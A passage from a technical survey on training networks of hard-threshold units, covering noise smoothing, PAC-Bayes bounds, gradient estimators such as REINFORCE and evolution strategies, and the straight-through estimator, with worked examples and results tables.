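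The noise needs a continuous density. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) considers noise stored with b bits, which can take at most 2ᵇ values. The average output is then also a step function, so its derivative is zero between the jumps. Comparing the average outputs at two pre-activations a small distance apart still gives a usable slope.

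Ikemoto's own units add a variation. Each compares its pre-activation with two independent noise values and fires only if it exceeds exactly one of them. The average output is 2F(a)(1 − F(a)), a hump with a maximum of 0.5 where F(a) = ½, and the slope is

2(1 − 2F(a)) · p(a).

With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, a unit with a pre-activation of −0.5 has an average output of 0.267 and a slope of 0.661. Without noise, the same unit never fires on a constant input. Ikemoto stresses that the slope follows from the same noise that produces the output. Surrogate gradients, by contrast, are smooth functions that researchers choose by hand to replace the derivative of the step.

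### Random weights instead of random inputs

Bartlett and Downs put the noise in the weights. They observed that if the weights are random variables with smooth distribution functions, the probability that a hard-threshold unit takes one of its two values is continuously differentiable. Gradient descent can then adjust the parameters of the weight distributions.

For Gaussian weights, the firing probability has a simple form. Let the weight vector have mean μ, and let each weight have an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation s. The pre-activation for input x is μ·x plus the sum of the errors, each multiplied by its input. The variance of this sum is s²(x₁² + … + xₙ²), or s²|x|², where |x| is the length of the input vector. The sum is also Gaussian, so

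P(the unit fires) = Φ(μ·x/(s|x|)).

For any one input x, random weights are therefore equivalent to noise of level σ = s|x| before the threshold. In the running example, the only input is x = 1, so σ = s.

The two kinds of noise behave differently with other inputs. If the mean weights are −0.2 and 0.1, the error size s is 0.1 and the inputs are 3 and 4, the mean pre-activation is −0.2. The input has length 5, so the noise level is 0.5 and the unit fires with probability Φ(−0.4), or 0.345. Multiplying both inputs by ten also multiplies the noise by ten, so the probability stays the same. The output of a hard-threshold unit without a bias is also unchanged by this scaling, because the pre-activation keeps its sign. With noise fixed at 0.5, the larger inputs would reduce the firing probability to 0.00003 and the slope to almost zero.

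The algorithm of Bartlett and Downs has a computational framework similar to that of backpropagation, but it needs extra computation to estimate the gradients because the hidden units' outputs are random, so the units above them receive random inputs. Bartlett and Downs derived upper bounds on this extra computation. In two examples, their threshold networks performed similarly to sigmoid networks trained by backpropagation. These examples show that the method can work, but they give little evidence of how well it would work on larger networks.

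One reason to pursue the idea was that step units are significantly easier to build in silicon than units with a smooth response, as *The use of random weights for the training of multilayer networks* (1995) points out. The paper develops a random-weight algorithm for two-layer networks and extends it to any number of layers using internal representations, the patterns of activity in the hidden layers.

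Zhu and colleagues (2000), in *A training algorithm for multilayer neural networks of hard-limiting units with random bias*, made only the biases random. A random bias is the same as noise added to the pre-activation, so Gaussian noise gives Φ(a/σ) with a constant σ. They ran three simulations and again found performance similar to that of conventional backpropagation.

### The same formula in PAC-Bayes theory

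The formula for Gaussian weights later became useful for guaranteeing how well a network does on new data. PAC-Bayes theory applies to predictors drawn from a probability distribution over weights. It bounds their average loss on new data in terms of their training loss, the number of examples and how far the distribution is from one fixed before training. For Gaussian distributions with unit variance, that last quantity is ½|w − w₀|², where w and w₀ are the mean weights after and before training.

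Letarte, Germain and colleagues (2019), in *Dichotomize and Generalize*, applied the theory to networks whose units output −1 or +1 according to the sign of their input. They averaged over weights with unit variance and obtained erf(w·x/(√2|x|)) for a single unit. This equals 2Φ(w·x/|x|) − 1, which is the smoothed activation from Bartlett and Downs's setting with s = 1, rescaled to range from −1 to 1. They proved this by rotating the coordinates so that one axis points along the input. Only the weight component along that axis affects the output, so the integrals over the other components equal 1.

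Since the variance is fixed, a unit's output can become more deterministic only if its mean weights grow. The firing probability depends on the ratio of the weights to the noise, so doubling the weights has the same effect as halving the noise. The bound contains the term ½|w − w₀|², which penalises hardening the network in this way.

With one hidden layer, the average output can still be computed exactly, but this takes longer. Each of the d hidden units outputs −1 or +1, so there are 2ᵈ possible patterns. Letarte and colleagues multiply each pattern's probability by the output unit's average response to it, then add the results. The sum has eight terms for three hidden units but about 10³⁰ for 100, so for wide layers they sample patterns at random.

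For deeper networks, they also made the approximation that the outputs of each layer are independent, although units in the second hidden layer respond to the same random pattern below them. If two such units both copy a single lower unit that is on half the time, they are on together half the time, but the independence assumption gives a quarter. Fortier-Dubois, Leblanc and colleagues (2021) removed the approximation in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations* by passing the probability of every pattern from layer to layer. The computing time grows linearly with depth but exponentially with width, and their exact implementation ran out of memory for layers wider than 13 units.

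Letarte and colleagues tested their noisy networks on six two-class problems, with up to three hidden layers of 10 to 100 units. When they minimised only the training loss and a penalty on large weights, the test errors were close to those of ordinary networks with tanh, a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. In separating the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the noisy network had a test error of 1.9% and the tanh network 1.8%. The errors were 1.8% and 1.3% in separating 4s from 9s, and 3.0% and 3.5% on a set of web advertisements.

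Minimising the bound itself raised the test error on the low-against-high digit task to 5.2%, but guaranteed with 95% probability that the loss on new data is at most 0.160. Using half the data to choose the starting distribution and the other half to minimise the bound lowered the test error to 2.7% and the bound to 0.033. The guarantee applies to the average over the random networks, not to the single hard network that uses the mean weights.

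Researchers in this field still use the error function. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer of erf units and obtains its bounds from the function's largest slope and curvature, which are finite, unlike those of a step.

### How much noise to add

For a unit at distance d from the threshold, so that a = d or a = −d, the slope is φ(d/σ)/σ. Finding the noise level that maximises it takes one line of calculus. The logarithm of the slope is −ln σ − d²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to σ is

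−1/σ + d²/σ³ = (d² − σ²)/σ³.

This is positive for σ < d and negative for σ > d, so the slope is largest at σ = d, where it equals φ(1)/d, or about 0.242/d. In the running example d is 0.5, so the largest slope is the 0.484 found above.

The next table shows the effect of other noise levels. The last column gives the number of steps gradient descent takes, with η = 1 on the loss averaged over the noise, to bring the weight to zero, where the hard unit becomes correct.

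| Noise level σ | Average output at w = −0.5 | Slope at w = −0.5 | Steps until w ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.000015 | about 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.484 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.352 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.460 | 0.079 | 13 |

Too little noise reduces the slope far more than too much. A noise level five times below the best value reduces the slope by a factor of about 33,000, because the Gaussian density falls off exponentially with the square of d/σ, while a level ten times above it reduces the slope by a factor of only six. No single noise level suits every case, since the distance d differs between units and between examples.

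High noise causes a different problem because it flattens the loss. At σ = 5 the unit fires 46% of the time at w = −0.5 and 54% of the time at w = 0.5. The loss averaged over the noise is 0.27 at the failing weight and 0.23 at the correct one, compared with 0.5 and 0 for the hard unit. The slope still has the right sign here because there is only one example. When several examples conflict, the minimum of the averaged loss can move to a weight where the hard unit makes mistakes.

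A small data set shows this. Let the unit output H(x − t), with an adjustable threshold t. One example has x = 0 and target 0, and nine have x = 1 and target 1. The hard unit makes no errors for any t above 0 and up to 1. With noise, the derivative of the average loss with respect to t is zero where the pull of the single example balances that of the nine:

φ(t/σ) = 9φ((1 − t)/σ), which gives t = ½ − σ² ln 9.

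At σ = 0.1 the minimum lies at t = 0.478, near the middle of the gap. At σ = 0.5 it lies at −0.049, where the hard unit wrongly fires for x = 0. The change happens at σ ≈ 0.48. Above that level, the noisy unit performs best with a value of t that sacrifices accuracy on the single example for greater reliability on the other nine. That value is no longer the best one when the noise is removed, because the hard unit then gets the single example wrong.

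Very low noise does not work either. If t starts at −0.5, the nearest example is 0.5 away, and at σ = 0.1 the threshold barely moves. For this data set, σ = 0.25 works because it gives a usable slope at the start and a minimum at t = 0.363. If the weight on x can also change, gradient descent can increase it, which reduces the noise relative to the signal.

The same trade-off arises outside threshold networks. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), on planning with learned simulators of an environment, says Gaussian smoothing makes gradients smoother but less accurate, and uses this to justify decreasing the noise over time. Later work on threshold networks likewise lowers the noise level during training or learns it along with the weights.

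### Expected loss and the loss of the average output

There are two ways to combine a loss with noise, and they give different gradients. The expected loss computes the loss for each noisy output and then averages. The alternative is to average the outputs first and compute the loss of that average. In the running example, the target is 1 and the output is 0 with probability 1 − Φ, where Φ stands for Φ(w/σ). This gives

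expected loss: ½(1 − Φ), with gradient −½ φ(w/σ)/σ,

loss of the average output: ½(1 − Φ)², with gradient −(1 − Φ) φ(w/σ)/σ.

At w = −0.5 and σ = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.421 and its gradient is −0.242, while the loss of the average output is 0.354 and its gradient is −0.407. Gradient descent on either loss moves the weight in the right direction, and with η = 1 the weight passes zero in two steps. Above zero, the expected loss has the steeper gradient. At w = 0.5 its gradient is again −0.242, while that of the other loss has shrunk to −0.077 because the average output is already close to the target.

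The difference between the two losses is half the variance of the output. For squared error and any random output y with a fixed target t,

E[½(y − t)²] = ½(E[y] − t)² + ½ Var(y).

An output that is 1 with probability Φ and 0 otherwise has variance Φ(1 − Φ). In the example, the variance is 0.133, and the gap of 0.067 between the losses is half of that. Averaging the outputs of T units with independent noise divides the variance by T, so the expected loss of the array approaches the loss of the average output as T grows. With ten units, the gradient in the example is already −0.391.

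As the noise level goes to zero, both gradients approach the same spike at w = 0. Each integrates to −½ over all weights at every noise level, so the limit is −½δ(w). This is the generalised derivative of the hard unit's loss, which the chain rule could not give when applied directly to the step.

For targets between 0 and 1, the two losses can have different minima. If the target is 0.3, the loss of the average output falls to 0 when the unit fires 30% of the time. The expected loss at that point is 0.105, and it keeps falling as the unit fires less often, reaching 0.045 if the unit never fires. The expected loss includes a variance term, which is largest when the unit fires half the time, so minimising it pushes the unit away from its threshold.

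The expected loss is safer to minimize if the final network will run without noise. Noise before a threshold is equivalent to a random bias, so the expected training loss is an average over hard-threshold networks with different biases, and at least one of these networks must have a training loss no higher than the average. The loss of the average output can be lower than the loss of every such network. With a target of 0.3, for example, it can reach 0, although no hard unit gets below 0.045. The loss of the average output is appropriate if the network will average many noisy outputs when in use.

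Letarte and colleagues avoided the distinction through their choice of loss. For an output y and a target t that are both −1 or +1, they used ½(1 − ty), which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. This loss is linear in y, so averaging before or after computing it gives the same result. Squared error does not have this property. In a network with one noisy hidden layer and a linear output y = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ, the average output is Σⱼ vⱼΦ(aⱼ/σ), and the expected squared-error loss contains the additional term

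½ Σⱼ vⱼ² Φ(aⱼ/σ)(1 − Φ(aⱼ/σ)),

provided that the noise is independent between units. Both losses then have exact gradients that a program can compute without sampling, at about the cost of ordinary backpropagation.

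## Estimating the smoothed gradient in a network with hidden layers, 1992 to 2026

Adding noise before a threshold gives the expected loss a usable gradient, but ordinary backpropagation does not compute it because every pass through the network still contains a hard step. With one noisy hidden layer, a linear output and squared error, simple formulas give the gradient exactly. With several noisy layers, the exact calculation takes exponentially long, so training programs estimate the gradient from random samples. The estimators differ in bias, variance and the number of passes they need.

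### Backpropagation through a noisy pass

Backpropagating through many noisy passes and averaging the results fails for a step with Gaussian noise, as Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues showed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022). In the running example, a pass with noise value ξ has the derivative (H(w + ξ) − 1) · H′(w + ξ), which is 0 unless ξ equals −w exactly. The sampled derivatives therefore average 0, although the true gradient at w = −0.5 and σ = 0.5 is −0.242. They also have zero variance, so the error cannot be detected from their scatter.

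*Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) makes the same point about programs with if-else branches, where the derivative of each run contains no information about the jump between branches.

Replacing the step with a steep ramp removes the bias, but in most small samples the estimate looks precise and is badly wrong. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". If the output rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 around the threshold, the slope is 100 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere. In the running example, the noisy pre-activation lands on the ramp in about one pass in 207, so the average slope is the correct 0.484. However, there is a 78% chance that 50 passes all miss the ramp and give an estimate of exactly 0.

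### The exact average over all patterns

Computing the exact average takes too much computation for wide layers because, as in the PAC-Bayes networks, it covers all 2ⁿ patterns of a layer of n binary units. Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020), in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*, write the exact gradient as a chain of matrix products. Each layer has a vector of 2ⁿ pattern probabilities, and a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix gives the probability of each pattern in one layer given each pattern in the layer below. Multiplying these matrices from the loss downwards is backpropagation with patterns in place of units.

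This is much faster than listing every combination of patterns across the layers. Three layers of five units have 32,768 combinations, but the matrices are only 32 by 32. Shekhovtsov and colleagues used a network of this size to measure the errors of methods that need less computation.

### The on-off difference

The gradient for a single hidden unit has a simple form. Let the unit have inputs xᵢ, pre-activation a and firing probability F(a), which is Φ(a/σ) for Gaussian noise. For a given input to its layer, let L₁ be the expected loss with the unit forced on and L₀ the expected loss with it forced off, both averaged over the noise in the other units. The expected loss is then

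E[L] = F(a) · L₁ + (1 − F(a)) · L₀.

The weight wᵢ changes how often the unit fires. It does not change L₁ or L₀, because the layers above receive only the 0 or 1. Differentiating gives (L₁ − L₀) · F′(a) · xᵢ. If the layers below are also noisy, the inputs vary from pass to pass, and we average over them:

∂E[L]/∂wᵢ = E[(L₁ − L₀) · F′(a) · xᵢ].

In the running example, L₁ is 0, L₀ is 0.5 and F′(a) is 0.484, so the gradient is −0.242. When the same unit feeds a linear output through a weight of 0.3, L₁ is 0.245 and L₀ is still 0.5. The gradient becomes −0.123, whereas backpropagation through the hard step gave 0. The gradient's sign depends only on which state has the lower loss. *Report on Learning Rules for Discrete-valued Networks* (2023) states this in terms of reward, saying that a unit should fire more often if firing has a higher expected reward than staying silent.

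The formula uses the change in the loss across the whole jump, and the slope of the loss at the sampled output cannot replace it in general. Let ℓ(h) be the loss as a smooth function of the unit's output h. Adding k(3h² − 2h³) to ℓ leaves its slopes at h = 0 and h = 1 unchanged but raises ℓ(1) − ℓ(0) by k. A rule that uses only those two slopes gives the same answer for both losses, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that no such rule is exact for every differentiable loss with the common discrete distributions. Their estimators are exact only for polynomials up to a chosen degree. The straight-through estimator also uses a slope in place of the difference.

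The on-off difference is unbiased but slow to compute. After one noisy pass, a program has to flip each hidden unit separately, rerun the layers above it and compare the two losses, so 1,000 hidden units require 1,000 extra partial passes. Flynn (2017), in *Measure Valued Differentiation for Stochastic Neural Networks*, faced a similar problem in noisy threshold networks with loops, where writing each derivative as a scaled difference of two averages takes one simulation per parameter. Flynn proposed measuring the change along a single random direction in the space of all parameters instead.

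### The score-function estimator

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, found an unbiased estimator that needs only one pass for all units. Let P(h) be the probability of a complete pattern h of hidden outputs, and L(h) its loss. The expected loss is the sum of P(h)L(h) over all patterns. Since the derivative of P equals P times the derivative of ln P,

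∂E[L]/∂wᵢ = Σₕ L(h) · ∂P(h)/∂wᵢ = E[L(h) · ∂ln P(h)/∂wᵢ].

The last expression is an average over patterns that occur with their natural probabilities, so running the network once gives a sample of it. P(h) is a product with one factor per unit, and the weight wᵢ appears directly only in its own unit's factor. If that unit's output is h, the derivative of the logarithm, called the score, is

(h − F(a)) / [F(a)(1 − F(a))] · F′(a) · xᵢ.

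For a positive input, the score is positive if the unit fired and negative if it did not. Gradient descent therefore makes the sampled output less likely in proportion to the loss that followed it. Williams wrote the rule for maximising a reward, which reverses the sign, and named this family of algorithms REINFORCE. REINFORCE applies to threshold units with any noise that has a differentiable distribution function.

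In the running example, the unit fires with probability 0.159, in which case the loss and the estimate are both 0. With probability 0.841 it does not fire. The loss is then 0.5 and the score is −0.575, so the estimate is their product, −0.288. The mean estimate is 0.841 × (−0.288), or −0.242, which is the correct gradient.

The hidden units need only the value of the loss, not a backward pass or any information about the network above them. Williams showed that a program can backpropagate through the smooth parts of the network and use the score at each random unit, and that the combined estimate remains unbiased.

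Williams reported that REINFORCE, although unbiased, "is generally very slow even when it succeeds", and that some obvious choices of reward had severe false maxima. There was also no general proof of convergence. In one simple version, a unit has a small probability of settling permanently on the worse of two outputs, even though its average update is always towards the better one.

### Why the variance grows and how to reduce it

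The gradient estimate for each unit uses the loss of the whole network, including parts the unit cannot influence. In the running example, adding 1 to the loss whether or not the unit fires leaves the gradient unchanged at −0.242. But the estimator now returns 3.05 when the unit fires and −0.863 when it does not, and its variance rises from 0.011 to 2.04. Firing is the correct output, yet each time the unit fires, the update pushes the weight strongly in the wrong direction.

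Other units have the same effect, except that their contributions are also random. Suppose a network has 100 copies of the unit in the running example, each with its own weight and noise, and the total loss is the sum of their losses. The gradient for each weight is still −0.242, but each estimate now includes the losses of 99 unrelated units.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the loss before multiplying by the score. This adds no bias as long as b does not depend on the unit's own output, because the score averages to zero. That average is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the derivative of their sum is 0. *Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity* (2026) uses this argument for spiking neurons and suggests a running average of past values as the baseline.

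The constant baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is E[L·s²]/E[s²], where s is the score. *Collective is different* (2025) derives this formula and estimates both averages from samples. For a single binary unit, the baseline equals F(a)L₀ + (1 − F(a))L₁, or 0.079 in the running example. The table shows the variance of the gradient estimate for one weight.

| Baseline | One unit | 100 units |
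|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 3,060 |
| Mean loss | 0.204 | 6.00 |
| Best constant | 0 | 5.80 |

With one unit, the best baseline is 0.079, which makes the estimator return −0.242 whether or not the unit fires. But calculating this baseline requires L₁ and L₀, and anyone who knows those can use the on-off difference directly. Subtracting the mean loss of 0.421 increases the estimator's variance, because 0.421 is further from 0.079 than 0 is.

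With 100 units, the mean loss is nearly as good a baseline as the best constant. The remaining variance comes from the random fluctuations of the other 99 units, so it grows in proportion to their number. To reduce the standard deviation of the gradient estimate to the size of the gradient, a program must average 99 passes with the best baseline and about 52,000 without one.

Williams recommended a baseline that follows recent rewards, and reported that it could greatly speed up convergence. Simulations by Peter Dayan suggested only a slight further gain from the variance-minimising baseline. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains that, for a unit with several possible outputs, subtracting the mean loss turns the exact gradient into a weighted sum of differences in loss between outcomes. With two outcomes, the sum reduces to the on-off difference.

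A program can also use paired samples, running the network twice with mirrored random numbers and multiplying the difference between the two losses by the noise. Any constant part of the loss cancels, so the program doesn't need to estimate a baseline. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) lists ARM and DisARM as estimators of this kind for binary decisions. It also describes REBAR and RELAX, which subtract a correction based on a smooth version of the discrete variable.

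### Sampling errors in deeper networks

Shekhovtsov and colleagues compared several estimators with the exact gradient in their network, which had three layers of five units and classified points in a plane. Their method starts from the on-off difference and assumes that flipping one unit changes the firing probabilities in the next layer only slightly. It can then estimate the effects of all the flips in a single backward pass, though the approximation introduces some bias. Its error with one sample was no larger than ARM's with 1,000 samples. Its advantage was larger for layers further from the output, where more random units lie between the weight and the loss.

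Researchers noted in 2020 that nobody had applied REBAR, RELAX or ARM to networks of this kind with more than two layers. These methods need a separate pass for each layer, so the computation they require grows with the square of the depth.

In a larger test, Shekhovtsov and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10. REINFORCE diverged unless the learning rate was so small that they saw no progress. With input-dependent baselines, it could in principle reduce the loss, but the learning rate still had to be very small. Their own biased method trained stably on the same task. REINFORCE needed such small learning rates because its gradient estimates have high variance. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues explain in their survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) that unbiased gradients guarantee convergence under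 standard conditions, while low variance allows the larger steps that make training fast.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies add Gaussian noise to all the weights and use only the resulting losses. For a list of weights θ and P pairs of mirrored perturbations, the gradient estimate is

g = 1/(2Pσ) · Σᵢ [L(θ + σεᵢ) − L(θ − σεᵢ)] · εᵢ,

where each εᵢ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the loss is lower in the direction εᵢ than in the opposite direction, gradient descent moves the weights towards εᵢ. The function being minimised is the loss averaged over Gaussian weights, the same kind of objective that Bartlett and Downs used in 1992. The formula requires no derivative of the network, so hard thresholds cause no special difficulty.

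In the running example, the two losses in a pair differ only if the magnitude of the noise exceeds 0.5, which happens 32% of the time. The estimate is minus that magnitude when the losses differ and 0 when they don't. Its mean is again −0.242 and its variance is 0.142. Two unpaired perturbations, each multiplied by its own loss, would give a variance of 0.270 with the same number of passes.

The estimate from a single unpaired perturbation has a variance of 0.541, about 49 times that of the score-function estimate, although both use one loss value. Its variance is higher because it changes with the exact size of the noise even when the unit's output stays the same. Averaging the noise over all values that produce the same output removes this excess variance and gives the score-function estimate. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation*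 (2026) splits the variance in the same way for a step with discrete Gaussian noise.

The variance of the evolution strategies gradient estimate grows with the number of weights, which is usually far larger than the number of units. If the loss is nearly linear over the range of the noise, the expected squared error of the estimate from one pair is d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of weights. Averaging over P pairs divides this error by P.

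### A low-rank version for spiking networks

Storing a separate perturbation for every weight also takes a lot of memory. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (Patankar and Gowda, 2026) reduces the memory needed by using an existing method called EGGROLL. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns. The perturbation is ABᵀ/√r, where dividing by √r keeps the size of the noise the same for every r. The program regenerates A and B from a stored seed when it needs them.

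Their network classifies handwritten digits from N-MNIST, a data set recorded with a sensor that registers changes in brightness. It has 2,312 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 output neurons, one for each digit. Each neuron adds its input to a decaying internal voltage, emits a spike when the voltage reaches a threshold, and then resets to zero. The first weight matrix has 147,968 entries, but a perturbation with r = 1 requires only 2,376 random numbers.

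Patankar and Gowda scored each perturbed network by the log-probability it gave to the correct digit, computed from the output neurons' firing rates. They chose this over classification accuracy because accuracy is itself a step function. They ran evolution strategies for 100 generations, each a round of perturbation and update. The table shows averages over three runs, with standard deviations for accuracy.

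| Training method | Test accuracy | Time per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient | 94.03% ± 0.28 | 31.69 s |
| Full-rank evolution strategies | 76.17% ± 6.07 | 13.00 s |
| EGGROLL, r = 1 | 78.75% ± 0.58 | 3.41 s |
| EGGROLL, r = 2 | 72.27% ± 12.00 | 5.96 s |
| EGGROLL, r = 4 | 79.21% ± 0.64 | 5.82 s |
| EGGROLL, r = 8 | 72.80% ± 6.08 | 5.88 s |

The best low-rank result is about 15 percentage points below that of surrogate-gradient training, which replaces the step's derivative with a hand-chosen function. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap mainly to the limited number of generations, but they did not test longer runs. Accuracy does not rise steadily with r, and one of the three runs at r = 2 reached only 58.42%, so three runs are too few to order the versions by accuracy.

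The 2.23-fold speedup at r = 4 is not due to the low rank alone, because the program evaluated the full-rank copies one after another but the low-rank copies all at once. The method is attractive mainly because it could train networks on brain-inspired chips that cannot run backpropagation, but Patankar and Gowda did not test it on such a chip or measure its energy use.

### Noisy sigmoids that become steps

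Backpropagation through a noisy pass works if the activation function is smooth. In *Experiments in Neural-Network Control of a Free-Flying Space Robot*, Wilson (1995) replaced each step function with a sigmoid during training, added noise to the sigmoid's input, and used ordinary backpropagation for the backward pass. After training, Wilson removed the noise and restored the step functions. Wilson and Rock (2002) published the method as "noisy backpropagation" in *Gradient-based parameter optimization for systems containing discrete-valued functions*.

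Without noise, a sigmoid network can rely on intermediate outputs that a step cannot produce. Wilson's example is a robot that needs one unit of thrust from two thrusters. The sigmoid network sets each to 0.5, but on-off thrusters then either both fire or both stay off. Noise discourages such solutions because it makes the output of a unit on the steep part of its sigmoid vary widely, and the variance term in the expected squared error penalises this. Training therefore moves the unit towards the flat parts of the curve, where the sigmoid and the step nearly agree.

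The noise must be wide compared with the steep part of the sigmoid. If the sigmoid is Φ(a/τ), it equals a step function averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. Adding noise with standard deviation σ then gives an average output of Φ(a/√(σ² + τ²)). With τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this is the average output of a hard unit with noise of standard deviation 0.51. Individual outputs are close to 0 or 1 most of the time, so the expected loss is also close to that of a noisy hard unit.

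Wilson first trained a network with three inputs, five hidden threshold units and four outputs to imitate a larger sigmoid network with random weights, using ten starting points at each of seven noise levels. Without noise, the error rose sharply when steps replaced the sigmoids used in training. As the noise increased, the trained network became less accurate with sigmoids but more accurate with steps, until the two nearly matched. The weights feeding the hidden units also grew, which made the sigmoids steeper. The same pattern appeared when the network learned which thrusters a robot should fire, and noise levels from about 0.5 to at least 3 worked well.

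In a harder test, the steps were outside the network, in the robot's thrusters, which could push forwards, push backwards or stay off. To pass the training error back through them, Wilson modelled each thruster as the sum of two sigmoids. When the real thrusters replaced this model, the error was lowest at a noise level of about 0.15, where it approached that of a network trained directly on the best thruster choices. Above 0.2 the error rose again, because the noise blurred the "off" level between the two sigmoids.

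Wilson also demonstrated the controller on a 70-kilogram robot floating on a granite table. After several thruster failures, the robot regained stability within 5 seconds and came close to its best performance within 2 minutes. Much of the fast recovery came from direct connections between inputs and outputs, which gave the network a working linear controller to start from, so the demonstration does not isolate the effect of the noise.

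The networks in all of these experiments had only one layer of step functions. Wilson warned that the error signal could fade as it passed through many layers of nearly flat sigmoids, and suggested raising the noise gradually in that case.

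## The straight-through estimator, 1993 to 2016

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard step in the forward pass and replaces its derivative with a non-zero number in the backward pass. Like ordinary backpropagation, it needs only one pass in each direction. The resulting gradient estimate is biased, and in some networks it has the wrong sign. Researchers adopted the estimator because it has low variance and trained networks on which unbiased estimators made little progress.

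### Borrowing the slope of a sigmoid

An early version of the straight-through estimator comes from work on recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and feed their hidden outputs back in as inputs. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained sigmoid networks to recognise strings that follow a simple grammar. On strings much longer than the training strings, 14 of 15 networks gradually lost track of their state, because they stored it in continuous values that drifted. Thresholding these values after training did not help, and in one example it reduced accuracy on the training set from 100% to 85%.

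Zeng and colleagues therefore thresholded the values during training as well, and used the sigmoid's slope in place of the step's derivative in the chain rule. The new networks learned the same grammars and stayed stable on strings of any length. They needed about 30% more passes through the training data, although they had to meet a stricter stopping rule.

Goodman and Zeng (1994), in *A learning algorithm for multi-layer perceptrons with hard-limiting threshold units*, applied this "pseudo-gradient" to layered networks. They argued that it always points downhill if the network has one hidden layer. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Discrete Recurrent Neural Networks for Grammatical Inference*, explain the intuition for a single step function. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is above 0 and a lower output would reduce the error. The sigmoid's slope is positive, unlike the step's, so it correctly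 indicates that the pre-activation should fall. The slope also grows towards the threshold, so its size indicates how near the jump is.

The same reasoning applies to the error on a single example in a network with one hidden layer and one hard output unit. Suppose the output is 0 and the target is 1. The pseudo-gradient raises the pre-activation of every hidden unit whose outgoing weight is positive and lowers the pre-activation of every hidden unit whose outgoing weight is negative. Any hidden unit that flips raises the output unit's pre-activation, so the output either stays wrong or becomes right.

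This does not extend to a whole data set. Examples that the network already classifies correctly have zero error and do not affect the update, but an update that flips a hidden unit for one example may also flip it for these and cause the network to misclassify them.

With a second hidden layer, the estimated gradient can have the wrong sign even for a single example. Suppose a lower unit, currently off, feeds two upper units, A and B, through weights of 1. A has a pre-activation of −0.2 and B has −1.5, so both are off. The output is A − 2B and the target is 1. Turning the lower unit on would raise the pre-activations to 0.8 and −0.5, so only A would switch on and the output would be correct. But the backward pass adds both paths, weighted by the sigmoid's slopes of 0.248 and 0.149, which gives 0.248 − 2 × 0.149, or about −0.05. This has the wrong sign, because turning the lower unit on would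 increase the output, and gradient descent pushes the unit further below its threshold.

### Random outputs and a name

Geoffrey Hinton taught a version with random outputs in the lecture *Using noise as a regularizer*, part of a 2012 online course. In the forward pass, each hidden unit computes a sigmoid probability p and outputs 1 with that probability. The backward pass treats the unit as if it had output p. Hinton said this was not exactly correct, but close to correct if each unit contributes only a little to each unit in the layer above. Training was slower, perhaps by several times, and the networks fit the training data worse but did significantly better on test data.

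The slides for the course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, describe using such units to compress a document into a 30-bit code. The original method added noise to the inputs of sigmoid units during training, as Wilson had done for the space robot, and thresholded the units afterward. Alex Krizhevsky later found it easier to use random binary units during training.

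In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons*, Bengio (2013) credited Hinton with an even simpler rule, which is to backpropagate through the threshold as if it were the identity function. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. According to both papers, the estimator is biased, and its sign is correct for a single layer of neurons but not guaranteed to be correct with more hidden layers.

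### The algorithm

Let r(a) be the replacement derivative. For each training example, the program does the following:

1. In the forward pass, it computes each unit's pre-activation a and its hard output h, which is H(a), or H(a + ξ) if the unit is noisy. Only h goes on to the next layer.
2. It computes the loss L and, starting from the top, the derivative ∂L/∂h for each hard unit.
3. It multiplies ∂L/∂h by r(a) where the chain rule would require H′(a).
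4. It multiplies the result by the input xᵢ to get the derivative for the weight wᵢ, and by wᵢ to get that input's share of the derivative for the layer below.

The recursion for hidden units is therefore the one from ordinary backpropagation with one factor changed:

δⱼ = r(aⱼ) · Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ.

The table shows the values of the three common choices of r(a) at different distances from the threshold. The last column gives the number of steps each choice takes to move w from −10 to w ≥ 0 at η = 1, for the single hard unit with input 1, target 1 and no noise.

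| Replacement derivative | a = −0.5 | a = −2 | a = −10 | Steps from w = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Window: 1 if \|a\| ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | never arrives |
| Slope of the logistic sigmoid | 0.235 | 0.105 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |

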